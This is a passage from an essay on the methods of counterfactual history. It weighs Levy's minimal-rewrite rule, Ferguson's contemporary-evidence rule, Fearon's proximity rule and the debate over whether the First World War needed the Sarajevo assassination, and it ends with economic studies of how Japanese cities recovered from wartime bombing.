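If Austria-Hungary needed a pretext to attack Serbia, and several kinds of outrage could have supplied one, the Sarajevo murder was a SUIN condition of the attack. If only the murder could have supplied the pretext, it was a necessary condition.

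Mahoney and Barrenechea consider necessary-condition and SUIN counterfactuals the most useful for testing explanations of single cases. Podestà and Madia (2025) explain in *Contrasting and combining the historical counterfactual method and the synthetic control method* that if an event was necessary for an outcome, its absence is sufficient to prevent that outcome. Their example is the conventional view that Bush's election was a necessary condition for the Iraq War. The election was not necessary if Harvey is right that Gore would also have invaded.

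Mahoney and Barrenechea also find that comparing two necessary conditions tends to favour small and contingent events. An example with invented numbers shows why. Of 100 possible versions of the summer of 1914, ten lead to a European war. The alliance system exists in 80 versions and the assassination happens in 15, and both are present in all ten that lead to war. Both are therefore necessary for war that summer. But war follows in two-thirds of the versions with the assassination and in only one-eighth of those with the alliances. The assassination is much closer to being sufficient, so it looks like the more important condition. It is also easier to remove, since it is absent from 85 of the 100 versions.

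García-Montoya and Mahoney use a related framework in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, defining contingency as the percentage of possible cases in which the event does not happen. In the example, contingency is 85 per cent for the assassination and 20 per cent for the alliances. This definition is close to Levy's corollary, but stated in terms of sets. It has the same weakness, because nobody can list and count the possible summers of 1914. The percentages therefore express a historian's judgment about what was likely and are not independent evidence for it.

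Their test of necessity is more practical. The analyst keeps the circumstances fixed and varies the event, looking for the closest case in which the event is missing but the outcome still occurs. The larger the change needed to reach that case, the more necessary the event was. For the archduke's death, one nearby case is that Princip kills only Sophie. If Austria-Hungary would have gone to war over her murder, the archduke's death was not very necessary, even if there would have been peace had both gone home safely.

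Mahoney and Barrenechea also describe a tension between important counterfactuals and plausible ones, which they discuss alongside the question of how generally to describe an event. Princip firing at that particular corner is a very specific event that could easily not have happened, but its absence might have made little difference. The absence of any crisis in the Balkans would have mattered a great deal, but it is much harder to imagine a realistic 1914 without one.

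### Does the rule keep historians to separable causes?

None of this explains why a small change should be a better guide than a large one. Helen Zhao, in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, answers that the rule steers historians towards modular systems. She defines these strictly, as systems in which each cause has only one effect, although an effect may have several causes. If a historian changes one thing in such a system and expects a different outcome, they can attribute the difference to that change.

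Zhao's argument uses the philosopher Adrian Currie's idea that some outcomes become nearly inevitable because a long series of earlier events makes them more likely and closes off the alternatives. The giant size of sauropod dinosaurs, for example, depended on their body shape, their egg-laying habits and pressure from predators, so we would have to alter all of these to remove it. Zhao infers that an outcome that takes a lot of rewriting to change probably belongs to a tangled system, so historians who follow the rule will tend to avoid such systems. She presents this as a hypothesis to check case by case.

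The long list of causes behind gigantism does not by itself show that the system is tangled, because by her own definition an effect in a modular system can have many causes. The system would be tangled if those causes also had other effects. For example, if egg-laying affected the dinosaurs' later survival in some way unrelated to their size, it would be hard to say how much of a difference in survival was due to size. Nixon's election presents the opposite problem, because changing very few votes would have changed a cause that was connected to almost everything in American policy. Historians who follow the rule avoid tangled causes only if "minimal" already means that the change disturbs little else.

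Zhao admits that the rule is ambiguous about what should change minimally. One of her examples is *Darwin Deleted* (2013), in which the historian Peter Bowler imagines the history of science without Charles Darwin. Bowler concludes that theories of evolution would still have emerged, but that natural selection would have had a smaller role in them, or none, in the nineteenth century. Robert Richards objected that someone else, such as Alfred Russel Wallace, would probably have produced a very similar theory. Zhao takes this to mean that Bowler broke the minimal-rewrite rule. But removing one man is a small change. Richards's objection is about what would have happened afterwards, so it is better to treat it as a challenge to Bowler's connecting principles.

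Currie notices the same ambiguity in his reply to Zhao. The rule might require a small antecedent, or a small step from the antecedent to the consequent. He doubts that the difference matters much, because people usually choose outlandish antecedents to reach outlandish consequents. His example is a comic by Sydney Padua in which the mathematician Ada Lovelace survives her cancer, Charles Babbage builds his calculating engine, and the two fight crime.

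Levy says explicitly that the rule requiring a small change applies to the antecedent (the change to the past) and not to the consequent (the outcome). The difference matters for Sarajevo, where a wrong turn may have led to a world war. If the rule also required a small change in the outcome, historians would have to reject that possibility before looking at the evidence. The analysis is meant to find out how much the outcome would have changed, so historians can't require that change to be small before they begin.

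Currie begins his defence of the rule by distinguishing it from Lewis's theory, which gives the conditions under which a counterfactual is true, while the rule advises historians on which counterfactuals to consider. He connects the two by reading the rule as advice to "try and say things that have a reasonable chance of being true". This connection is too simple, because a counterfactual with a remote antecedent can easily be true. For example, if the Soviet Union had been a democracy in 1945, it would have held contested elections.

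Currie's more specific reasons for preferring small changes are better. First, a large rewrite is ambiguous, because there are many ways to carry it out and no obvious way to decide which is closest to the actual world. Second, historians know the actual world best. If an imagined world is close to ours, the same regularities probably hold in it, and particular facts about our world limit what could have happened there. Currie calls this "cross-world actualism", after the geologists who explained the distant past by processes they could still observe.

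He illustrates this with Lovelace's education. Her mother had her taught mathematics to counter the influence of her father, the poet Lord Byron. Would Lovelace still have written her famous paper on Babbage's analytical engine if her mother had chosen philosophy instead? A historian can investigate whether philosophy was available to a girl in her position, whether the choice was really her mother's, and whether something else would have led Lovelace to mathematics anyway. These are all questions about the actual past, whereas there is hardly anything a historian could look up about Padua's crime-fighters.

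Currie thinks Zhao may be right that modularity breaks down in large rewrites, but his own reasons do not depend on that. Even if a historian could separate all the causes in a distant world, she would still know less about how that world worked. He leaves open whether something else could justify taking large rewrites seriously.

### Too much or too little

Paul Schroeder doubted that a change of any size could help explain what really happened, writing that a major counterfactual "will change too much, and a minor one too little". Lebow comes close to agreeing. He says that a counterfactual that makes only one small change but is still powerful enough to test a theory is "probably an oxymoron".

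Levy replies that Schroeder underestimates how much can follow from a small event, citing the assassination and the 2000 election. He adds that a small change can be informative even if it makes no difference to the outcome. If Gore would also have invaded Iraq, we learn that the war did not depend on Bush.

This answers Schroeder only in part. A small change can show that an outcome depended on an event without showing why the event was so dangerous. Levy himself warns that the last link in a causal chain is not always the most important. A dropped pass near the end of a football game may decide the result, but many earlier plays helped decide it too. Imagining that the archduke survived might show that his death was necessary for war in 1914, but it would not explain why one murder could draw most of Europe into it.

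Schroeder himself worked backward from a lasting peace. He asked what would have had to be different for it to happen, then judged how many changes that required and how difficult they were. Levy considers this an equally valid use of counterfactuals. It tests how stable the outcome was, while the usual method tests how much one event mattered. It also partly avoids Schroeder's dilemma, because he did not have to choose a single change of the right size. But his list of required changes depends on his view of what caused the war, and if Lebow is right, one different turn by a driver would have been enough to preserve peace.

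Lebow suggests that historians can also get more out of small changes by combining several of them. He agrees with Max Weber that the more we disturb people's values, goals and circumstances, the harder it is to predict what they will do. But he thinks the kind of change matters more than the number, and that several realistic changes can be more plausible than a single unrealistic one, especially if they lead more directly to the imagined outcome. For the Armada, the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker suggest that better communication, different decisions by local commanders or better weather might have let the Spanish land an army in England. Supposing two or three of these changes together might be more reasonable than supposing that Spain had invented a new kind of warship.

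Replacing one contrived change with several realistic ones works only if there are few of them. If each realistic change had a 40 per cent chance and they were independent, three together would have had a 6.4 per cent chance, still much better than a contrived change with a 1 per cent chance. Five together would have had a chance of about 1 per cent, which removes the advantage. Several changes also make it harder to tell which one was responsible for the outcome. That matters to a historian asking what the weather contributed, though it may not matter to one asking whether Spain could have landed an army.

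Levy thinks historians can learn from trying to decide whether a change is small, even when it is hard to tell. He gives the example of asking whether the United States would have entered the First World War if German submarines had not attacked shipping. Before using this counterfactual, a historian has to ask how easily Germany could have forgone the attacks, which means studying what its leaders wanted, how they saw the war, what risks they would accept and what pressures they faced at home.

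## Must the alternative be one that people at the time considered?

A historian who asks how easily Germany could have given up its submarine attacks has to find out what choices its leaders thought they had. In his introduction to *Virtual History*, Ferguson applied a similar test to every counterfactual, counting an alternative as plausible only if historians can show "on the basis of contemporary evidence that contemporaries actually considered" it. Someone must also have recorded it, on paper or in another form, and the record must have survived and be one that historians accept as a valid source.

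First, Ferguson's rule limits how many possible pasts historians have to consider. Ferguson writes that no sensible person wants to know what would have happened in 1848 if everyone in Paris had suddenly grown wings. Most suggestions are less silly, but historians could argue endlessly about which ones deserve attention. Under the rule, they can look for the answer in an archive, and a critic can check the same letters and minutes.

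Studying the alternatives that people considered at the time also helps historians see events as those people saw them. People planned for several possible futures, and what happened was often not what most informed people had expected. A historian who studies only what happened may therefore misunderstand their decisions, because they were partly preparing for things that never happened.

Finally, Ferguson wanted to stop historians from inventing pasts to suit themselves. He had found this fault in a 1931 collection edited by J. C. Squire. There, André Maurois imagined that the French Revolution had been avoided, Winston Churchill that the South had won at Gettysburg, and Emil Ludwig that a liberal German emperor had lived longer. Ferguson thought all three were really asking how the world could have avoided the First World War, and he called this "retrospective wishful thinking". In a later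 collection, the contributors put themselves in the place of statesmen and made better decisions. Ferguson objected that they relied on knowing how the real decisions had turned out.

The statistician Andrew Gelman likes the rule because it resembles the way statisticians define causes. In their standard model, a patient has one potential outcome with a treatment and another without it, and researchers can observe only one. The options a leader considered are a little like the available treatments, and historians have to search the records to find out what those options were.

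The rule is harder to defend, though, as a guide to what could have happened. Ferguson says historians can infer the probability of an alternative only from contemporaries' surviving statements about the future. Yet he also argues that belief in providence, reason, class struggle or racial struggle made people overestimate how well they could predict. If they predicted poorly, their papers are good evidence of what they hoped and feared, but weaker evidence of how likely those outcomes were.

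### Accidents and missing records

Lebow objected in 2000 that the rule would severely restrict counterfactual research. It favours literate elites, deliberate decisions, and countries whose leaders felt safe enough to record or share their thoughts. It leaves out impulses, oversights, illness, bad weather and unconnected events that happen to coincide.

Even well-documented leaders can leave poor evidence of what they considered. For a book on Cold War crises, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries and interviewed former officials. They still found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's key decisions. Neither man shared all his reasoning with his closest advisers, and Khrushchev told various officials what they wanted to hear. A historian who relied on the records could include an option that Khrushchev mentioned only to please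 someone and miss one that he kept to himself.

In Lebow's best example involving illness, the Duke of Alba fell sick in 1572 while fighting the Dutch rebels for Spain. His inexperienced son took over the siege of Haarlem and refused the town's offer to surrender on terms, which prolonged the revolt. Philip II became convinced that the Dutch held out only because England supported them, and he decided to deal with England directly. Geoffrey Parker suggests that the Armada's defeat then opened North America to settlers from northern Europe.

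According to Lebow, Ferguson's rule would forbid historians to imagine that Alba had stayed healthy, or that the archduke's car had kept to its planned route at Sarajevo. These are odd examples, because both are roughly what people at the time expected. Officials had planned the route, and Alba's army presumably planned on having him in command. Ferguson's text supports a more generous reading, since he tells historians to give more weight to the possibilities that contemporaries contemplated than to an outcome they did not anticipate.

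So the rule lets historians remove a surprise from history but makes it much harder to add one. Lebow's other examples are John Hinckley killing Ronald Reagan, which Hinckley at least had considered, and Hitler dying in the traffic accident that nearly killed him in 1930. The accident is the clearest case of an alternative that the rule wrongly excludes. Whether Hitler could have died that day depends on the details of the crash, not on whether anybody had written about the possibility beforehand.

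Lebow is also unfair to describe Ferguson as scorning the idea that a trivial change, such as a different nose for Cleopatra, could have momentous consequences. Ferguson says there is no logical reason why it could not. He objects to inferring that the trivial thing was therefore *the* cause of the great event. He finds it more believable that Antony might have won if he had not delayed leaving Egypt.

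### A larger German army

Ferguson's own book on the First World War, *The Pity of War* (1998), is a good test of the rule. Lebow quotes its claim that "a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War". In 1913 General Erich Ludendorff had proposed adding 300,000 men to the German army. Ferguson argues that Germany could have afforded them, and that a stronger Germany would have been more restrained.

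Lebow says Ludendorff's plan breaks Ferguson's rule because the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, never seriously considered it. But the rule doesn't require the person in charge to have considered an alternative. The plan passes because Ludendorff, a contemporary, proposed it.

The rule allows the larger army, which is a problem because someone can propose a plan that nobody is able to carry out. Ferguson himself calls higher military spending in 1913 "politically impossible". In a 1994 article quoted in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, he blamed the German Empire's fiscal structure and domestic politics. To get the larger army, a historian would need an enabling counterfactual in which Germany had a different tax system or different politics, and either could also have changed Germany's foreign policy.

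Lebow also says that Ferguson gives no grounds for thinking that a stronger Germany would have been more peaceful. This goes too far. In a passage reproduced in The Concord Review's *World War One* (2024), Ferguson argues that Germany's leaders gambled on war because they believed they were losing the arms race and wanted to fight before they fell too far behind. If he is right, a larger army would have given them less reason to rush into war.

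But this assumes that Germany's rivals would have done nothing, when the continental powers were already responding to one another's military increases. Lebow points out that if France and Russia had each expanded by half as much as Germany, the German generals would have been no better off. Using Ludendorff's figure, that means 150,000 extra men each. A larger army might also have made German leaders more confident of winning, and so more willing to fight.

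### Britain stands aside

Ferguson also makes the more ambitious claim that if Britain had stood aside in 1914 "even for a matter of weeks", continental Europe could have become "something not wholly unlike the European Union we know today". He adds that Britain would have kept much more of its overseas power.

British neutrality easily satisfies the rule. In a review of the book, Jay Winter (1999) accepts that the Liberal cabinet was divided during the crisis. Even the comparison with the European Union has some support from the time. The London Review of Books notes that the Kaiser spoke before the war of a "United States of Europe", and that there is plenty of evidence that Germany wanted to impose a customs union on Europe.

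There is much less evidence after the first step. Ferguson had written about the same counterfactual in *Virtual History*. The entry *The Kaiser's European Union* in Uchronia, a catalogue of alternate histories, describes that chapter as mostly about how Britain came to enter the war, with a brief discussion at the end of what would have followed from neutrality.

Germany would have had to defeat France before anything like the European Union could follow. Ferguson says there is "no question" that it would have done so if Britain had never sent its army. Winter replies that Ferguson ignores much of the research on the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's plan for a quick victory in the west, which some historians consider logistically impossible. Winter says Ferguson also ignores how willing French conscripts were to fight and die, and thinks the British army played only a minor part in stopping the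 invasion.

A victorious Germany must then treat its neighbours well. The Virginia Quarterly Review reports Ferguson's argument that Germany would have respected the territory of France, Belgium and the Netherlands if assured of British neutrality. According to Lebow, Russia must also lose, other countries must benefit from German leadership and come to accept it, and Germany must want no more wars or colonies and gradually become liberal.

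Lebow says that Ferguson offers no chain of logic to connect a German victory with this peaceful Europe. That is too harsh about the early steps, since Ferguson does argue that German war aims would have been limited. It seems fair about the later ones, because evidence that Germany wanted to impose a customs union on its neighbours doesn't show that those neighbours would have been content to stay in it.

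Ferguson's explanation of why Britain went to war creates a further difficulty. He says that ministers supported the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, partly because they feared losing office to the Conservatives. If that fear was justified, a Liberal government that chose neutrality might soon have given way to a Conservative one readier to fight. Britain would then have entered the war after all, which would make this a redirecting counterfactual. Ferguson could answer that a few weeks' delay would have been enough, but then his argument depends on a quick German victory over France, which Winter doubts.

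Ferguson made a more modest claim at the war's centenary. According to Johnston (2014), in *A most surprising peacenik*, he said that Britain could have "lived with" an initial German victory and dealt with Germany's new European empire later. This version needs far fewer steps but leads to a much less attractive Europe.

### Evans and the charge of wishful thinking

Richard Evans attacked Ferguson and the whole genre in *Altered Pasts* (2013). In *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, a review of the book, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sets out Evans's main objections. Evans argues that historians have rules for handling evidence, but there is little or no evidence about events that never happened. He also objects that counterfactual writers give individual politicians the power to overturn "massive historical forces", and that their longer stories leave out too many steps. He finds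 no evidence that Germany would have had smaller war aims if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914.

Times Higher Education's *Altered Pasts* reports that Evans also thinks many "what if" stories are really "if only" stories, often written by conservatives who want to restore free will and the individual to history. In 1997 Ferguson had already told the journalist Sian Griffiths, for *The virtual past master*, that people would see a political subtext in his chapter on 1914 because they knew he was sceptical about the Maastricht treaty, which created the European Union. He said he had not approached the chapter that way, though he did think Britain would have done better to stay out of the war.

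The charge is still uncomfortable for Ferguson, who had criticised Squire's contributors for wishing away the same war. He could be right about 1914 whatever his motives, but they matter in judging a rule that was meant to prevent wishful thinking. People at the time considered many options, so a historian can follow the rule and still pick the option with the most agreeable sequel, then write that sequel with no documents to support it.

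Sunstein agrees that historians should dismiss counterfactuals that get the facts wrong, depend on wildly elaborate chains of events, or change so much that anything could follow, but he complains that Evans has no satisfactory objection to the rest. For example, Sunstein thinks it is legitimate to ask how things might have turned out if Barack Obama had listened to his vice-president and his chief of staff, who reportedly advised him against pressing ahead with health-care reform in 2010.

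He also points out that Evans uses counterfactuals himself. Evans thinks that if Britain had stayed out of either world war, Germany would probably have declared war on it anyway, with a much better chance of winning. John Charmley argued that a compromise peace with Hitler would have saved the British Empire. Evans replies by citing Churchill's warning in 1940 that Britain might become "a slave state". Evans considers Churchill's view at the time a better basis for speculation than Charmley's, which comes close to applying Ferguson's rule.

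Evans responds that historians seldom call a cause necessary and prefer to say "probably". Sunstein finds this inadequate, and he seems to be right, because calling a cause probably necessary still means that the outcome would probably not have happened without it.

The Counterfactual History Review's *Really?* (2014) makes a weaker reply, that Evans can hardly think counterfactual history a waste of time after spending years on a book about it. But Evans says the genre interests him as a part of modern intellectual history, and a historian can study a genre without thinking it a good way to do history.

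### Stricter and looser rules

Other scholars share Ferguson's interest in the choices people faced but change his test. Levy compares several of their proposals and drops the written-record requirement, because people don't write everything down and some records are lost.

The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen proposed a narrower rule in a 2007 article on critical junctures, the periods when choices can set institutions on a lasting course. They would allow only policy options that were "available, considered, and narrowly defeated by relevant actors". This excludes Ludendorff's larger army, which was not politically available. The rule is also closer to a judgment of probability, because an option that nearly won needed only a little more support.

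Schroeder's rule is broader. He wants historians to study both the alternatives that people considered and those they failed to see or take seriously. He would have them ask what else these people could have done in the circumstances, and what the likely results would have been.

Ferguson also thinks Ludendorff might have obtained a negotiated peace if he had offered to give up Belgium when his offensive stalled in April 1918. Lebow objects that Ludendorff doesn't seem to have thought of this. If nobody else considered it either, Ferguson has broken his own rule, but Schroeder could still study it as a missed opportunity. Allowing such options risks hindsight bias, since an option can look obvious to us only because we know that Germany lost.

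Levy asks why people neglected the option. If a message went astray in a system that normally worked, or an erratic leader ignored the option for no clear reason, then supposing that they had considered it is a small change. It is a larger change if they lacked the resources, thought the drawbacks too great or feared the reaction at home, because the historian would have to change those reasons too. Levy's test is the most useful of these because it separates options that people overlooked by chance from options they had good reason to avoid. It is also the hardest to apply, since it requires the kind of evidence about motives that Lebow and Stein often could not find.

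The table applies the four rules to the examples in this section. Some of the entries depend on facts that historians still dispute.

| Antecedent | Ferguson | Capoccia and Kelemen | Schroeder | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain stays neutral in August 1914 | Admits | Admit if the decision was close | Admits | Admits if the decision was close |
| Germany adds 300,000 men in 1913 | Admits, because Ludendorff proposed it | Exclude | Excludes if it was politically impossible | Excludes |
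| Ludendorff offers to give up Belgium in April 1918 | Excludes unless a record shows that someone considered it | Exclude unless it was narrowly defeated | Admits if he could have done it | Depends on why he neglected it |
| The archduke's car keeps to its route | Admits, though Lebow disagrees | Exclude, as it is not a policy option | Not covered | Admits |
| Hitler dies in the accident of 1930 | Excludes | Exclude, as it is not a policy option | Not covered | Admits |

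Levy can allow the two accidents because he treats the options leaders considered as only one way of finding a small change. The other rules are better suited to judging whether leaders chose well, since leaders cannot choose accidents. But a historian who wants to know how much depended on Hitler can learn a great deal by supposing he died in 1930, even if nobody at the time had thought of it.

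## Do small changes to history fade or grow?

Supposing that Hitler died in his 1930 traffic accident doesn't tell us how much of later history would have changed. The later twentieth century might have been almost unrecognisable, or another nationalist might have led Germany to act in much the same way.

### Multiplying along a chain

At even odds for each step, Lebow's story of Mozart and the world wars has a probability of about 3 per cent with five steps and 0.39 per cent with eight, which Lebow prints as .003. If A is the antecedent and s₁, s₂ and so on are the steps, the rule is:

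P(all the steps | A) = P(s₁ | A) × P(s₂ | A, s₁) × P(s₃ | A, s₁, s₂) × …

Each number is the chance of a step given that the antecedent and all the earlier steps have happened. Lebow's longer chain includes both "no First World War" and "no Hitler". Taken alone, the chance that Hitler never takes power might be 50 per cent. If the First World War, and so Germany's defeat, never happened, 95 per cent seems more reasonable. This change nearly doubles the result, to 0.7 per cent. Dependence between steps can also lower the total, as it did in the Nixon example. A president cautious enough to leave Castro in power in 1961 was less likely to bomb Cuba in 1962.

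A critic can't make a story less likely just by dividing it into more steps, either. If someone splits a step with a 50 per cent chance into two equally likely parts, each part must have a chance of about 71 per cent, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Giving each part 50 per cent would make the same story look half as likely.

Even a correctly calculated low probability counts against only one path. Lebow warns that the arithmetic has a conservative bias, because it can make the actual course of events look more secure than it was. But actual history is also a single path, and a well-informed Viennese who heard the twentieth century described in 1791 would have had good reason to find it wildly improbable.

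Suppose, with invented numbers, that a longer life for Mozart would have led to one of a thousand equally likely futures, 600 of them without a world war. Each future has a 0.1 per cent chance, but the chance of avoiding a world war is 60 per cent. A historian who claims there would have been no war therefore has to estimate the combined probability of all the routes to peace. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route gives only the probability of that route. The low odds of the Mozart story are a good reason to reject that story, but they are no reason to think that Europe would have followed the same course if he had lived longer.

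### Fearon's automata and the proximity rule

In his chapter of the 1996 volume, Fearon used a cellular automaton as a simple stand-in for history to study how the effects of a change spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* describes such automata as systems of identical cells, each in one of a limited number of states. At each time step, all the cells update together by a rule that depends only on their immediate neighbourhood. According to Levy, Fearon's main lesson is that even a very simple system like this can be regular in the short run and irregular in the long run.

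Two rules, chosen for their simplicity, show what can happen to a small change, such as turning one cell black in a long row of white cells.

- Under the spreading rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and otherwise becomes white.
- Under the majority rule, a cell takes whichever colour is more common among itself and its two neighbours.

The table compares the altered row with a row that stayed white throughout.

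| Step | Cells that differ, spreading rule | Cells that differ, majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 |
| 15 | 16 | 0 |

Under the majority rule, the black cell's neighbours outnumber it, so the change disappears at once. Under the spreading rule, the number of differing cells sometimes falls between the steps shown, but on an endless row it never returns to zero, and the outermost difference moves one cell further out at every step.

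Both systems are deterministic, so anyone who knows the rule and the starting row can work out every later row. Historians know neither the exact rules of social life nor the full state of the world at the point of divergence. Under the spreading rule, being wrong about one cell has the same effect as changing it, so one mistake at the start leaves sixteen cells wrong after fifteen steps. After one or two steps, though, the mistake has reached only the nearest neighbours, and most of the forecast is still right.

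This reasoning underlies Fearon's proximity rule, which says to judge a counterfactual only when we understand the mechanisms well and the distance in time and space is small enough that "multiple mechanisms do not interact, yielding chaos". In Lebow's summary, the antecedent should seem likely to bring about the intended consequent and little else.

Cleopatra's nose shows why "little else" belongs in the rule. If Cleopatra had been less attractive, the First World War might not have happened. A disturbance to Roman politics in the first century BC would have changed who met and married, and after enough generations the people of 1914 would have been different people, perhaps living in different states. But the same is true of a storm off Alexandria that delayed a few ships. And if her nose was a cause of the war in this sense, it was equally a cause of the Reformation and the invention of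 the piano. It doesn't explain why Europe went to war in 1914 when it could have stayed at peace. Under the proximity rule, a historian can ask how the change would have affected Antony's attachment to Cleopatra, because that effect is close to the change and we know something about how attraction works, but she has to stop long before 1914.

Lebow thinks Fearon's rule is unworkable because almost any antecedent has several consequences. He also thinks it would exclude some of the most important uses of counterfactuals, and he is most interested in cases where a small event seems to have had distant effects. Under the rule, a historian could argue that a healthy Duke of Alba would have accepted Haarlem's surrender in 1572, but could not extend the argument to the Armada and the founding of the United States, as Lebow does when he suggests that a continent may have been lost "for want of aspirin".

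He also cites an example from the systems theorist Magoroh Maruyama. In it, a city stands on the American plains because the first settler there woke to an especially beautiful morning and took it as a sign to stay. A researcher studying the city's origins a century later couldn't discover this. If such things happen, small causes do have distant effects, and a rule that ignores those effects gives a misleading picture of the past. But the example also supports Fearon. His rule is best understood as a limit on which claims historians can defend, and they can't defend a claim about a cause they can't discover.

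Levy takes a middle position. He allows longer chains as long as the historian admits how much less certain they are, although he notes that some trends, such as the value of the stock market as a whole, are easier to predict over the long term than the short term. Looking further ahead makes prediction harder when small differences multiply, but can make it easier when something keeps pulling the system back towards the same path.

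### Streetcars and the Spanish Armada

Historians who think a change would have faded need a redirecting counterfactual, which means saying what would have pulled history back.

The Armada is Lebow's main example. He thinks that if a Spanish army had landed in 1588, it would almost certainly have conquered England. Martin and Parker think that after such a conquest, Philip III, a far less capable king, would still have succeeded Philip II and would have had enormous difficulty holding together an already overextended empire. They believe the English would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon.

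England would then have been independent again, but Lebow points out that even a brief occupation might have had dramatic effects that Martin and Parker did not consider. An occupation of twenty years, for example, would have lasted past 1607, when English colonists founded Jamestown in Virginia. A Spanish government in London would have had little reason to permit a rival colony, and other settlers might have taken the land first. So even if the Spanish victory made little difference to whether England was independent in 1650, it could have greatly changed who lived in Virginia.

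In the Armada case, a weakness in the new situation undoes the change. In other cases, the original causes remain and produce another trigger for the same outcome. Many accounts treat the Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in February 1965 as an important cause of American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser at the time, disagreed: "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly."

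Levy connects the remark to a "powder keg" model, in which an explosion needs both powder and a spark. Without the attack on Pleiku, the Vietcong might have attacked another base a few weeks later. Levy adds that the Americans might also have deliberately behaved provocatively so they could escalate and blame the other side. Someone who relies on the streetcar argument therefore has to show both that more sparks were likely and that the powder would still have been dry when they came.

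The 1964 military coup in Brazil shows how hard it can be to tell whether a small change to history would fade or grow. The political scientist Alfred Stepan argued that social and economic conditions made a coup possible but not inevitable, and that President João Goulart's choices brought it about. Goulart proposed sweeping reforms that cost him allies in the army and the middle class. Twelve days later, by Stepan's account, there was still no coalition strong enough to overthrow him. Then junior sailors mutinied, Goulart treated them leniently, and senior officers united against him.

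Fearon finds this analysis more careful than most but thinks it stops too early. Stepan shows that different choices might have prevented the coup that happened, but he does not say in enough detail what would have followed if Goulart had kept his divided coalition together. If the political stalemate meant that no civilian could have governed for long, a coup might have come later for another reason, and Goulart's choices would mainly have affected when it came.

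### Would there have been a war without Sarajevo?

The same question divides scholars of the First World War. Lebow argues that several independent chains of causes happened to come together in 1914, and that the war also needed a catalyst, the assassination, which had separate causes of its own. In his view, small changes could easily have prevented either the coincidence or the assassination, and no other catalyst would have come in time.

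Part of Lebow's argument concerns German war plans. The Schlieffen Plan depended on defeating France before Russia could fight at full strength. He thinks that growing Russian power would have forced the German army to give up the plan by 1917 and adopt a more defensive strategy. Germany would then have had much less reason to strike first in a crisis.

Schroeder, who worked backward from a lasting peace, called the war "unavoidable" in the title of his essay. On this view, saving the archduke would remove one trigger but leave the reasons for war in place.

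Levy finds Lebow's picture of 1917 quite plausible, but uses it to argue against him. If Lebow can see that Germany's position was getting worse, German leaders could see it too, and they would have had a strong motive to fight before it was too late. Levy concludes that German behaviour would in all likelihood have caused the world war anyway. A passage in Lebow's review of Ferguson supports this, describing the chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg, as believing that a continental war was inevitable and that Germany's chances of winning it shrank every year.

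But a wish to fight soon is not enough to start a war. Lebow also stresses that Germany took the risk in July 1914 partly because its leaders thought they had to bolster Austria-Hungary, and the murder of Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, made that need seem urgent. Franz Ferdinand had been one of the main opponents of a war with Serbia, and had he lived, he could have argued against one in a later crisis. Levy accepts that a proper comparison should begin by asking whether the other factors that led to war in 1914 would have lasted or returned over the next two or three years.

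Each side's conclusion depends on how likely it thinks each later crisis was to cause a general war. Suppose that without the assassination there would have been three serious crises, one a year, before Lebow's window closed at the end of 1917. If each had a 20 per cent chance of becoming a general war, the chance of at least one such war would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Levy's argument implies that the risk would rise as the deadline approached. If it rose from 20 to 40 to 60 per cent, the chance of at least one war would be about 81 per cent.

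Lebow thinks war would almost certainly not have happened. If "almost certainly" means 90 per cent, each of the three crises must have carried a less than 4 per cent risk of war. For war to be 90 per cent likely by the same date, each must have carried a risk of more than 50 per cent. The record before 1914 does not strongly support either figure. Europe went through serious crises over Bosnia in 1908–9, Morocco in 1911 and the Balkans in 1912–13 without a general war, which would have been lucky if the risk had been over 50 per cent each time. But three escapes are too few to show that the risk was under 4 per cent, because even with a 20 per cent risk each time, Europe would have had about an even chance of escaping all three.

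These figures are rough, and the earlier crises may understate the later danger because Russia was much stronger in 1914 than in 1909. Even so, the evidence seems too weak to support near-certainty in either direction, and a war before 1918 looks neither inevitable nor like a fluke caused by a single mistake.

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, in *Historical Contingency* (1997), allows for such intermediate cases by defining contingency as sensitivity to initial conditions. An outcome is contingent to the extent that slightly different starting points would have led to something else, and necessary to the extent that many different starting points would have led to the same thing. An outcome can have a cause and still be contingent in this sense. Every cell in both of the toy automata above has a fully determined colour, but the colours of later cells depend on the cell we altered only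 under the spreading rule.

Under her definition, how sensitive an outcome is depends on how broadly we describe it. A war that began in July 1914 with an Austrian attack on Serbia was highly sensitive to events at Sarajevo. A war among the great powers before 1918 was less sensitive, because several crises could have led to it. This may explain some of the disagreement between Lebow and Schroeder, since it is easier to show that one particular war was an accident than to show the same of every war that could have replaced it.

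The definition also means that finding one small change that prevents an outcome isn't enough to call the outcome highly contingent. A historian would also need to know what happens under many other small changes. If the war still happens under nineteen out of twenty, it was fairly robust, even though the twentieth prevents it. Schroeder's method comes closer to examining the whole range of changes, while Lebow's identifies one condition on which a great deal may have depended. Nobody has a list of all the small changes that could have happened in 1914, so the definition clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

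### What happens when researchers can count?

For some smaller questions, researchers can compare many places changed by chance or outside force with places that were not. Three studies by economists differ on how long such changes last.

In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein looked for lasting effects of the American bombing of Japan. The raids hit 66 cities and destroyed almost half of their buildings. For 114 Japanese cities, some heavily bombed and others hardly touched, Davis and Weinstein compared each city's population growth between 1940 and 1947 with its growth between 1947 and 1960. They used data on deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the part of the wartime change caused by bombing.

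The estimated coefficient linking cities' losses up to 1947 to their later growth was close to −1, the value expected if cities made up all their losses. If bombing had set cities on a permanently lower path, their later growth would have been unrelated to their losses, and the coefficient would have been 0. The typical city regained its old place in the size ranking within about fifteen years. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took longer.

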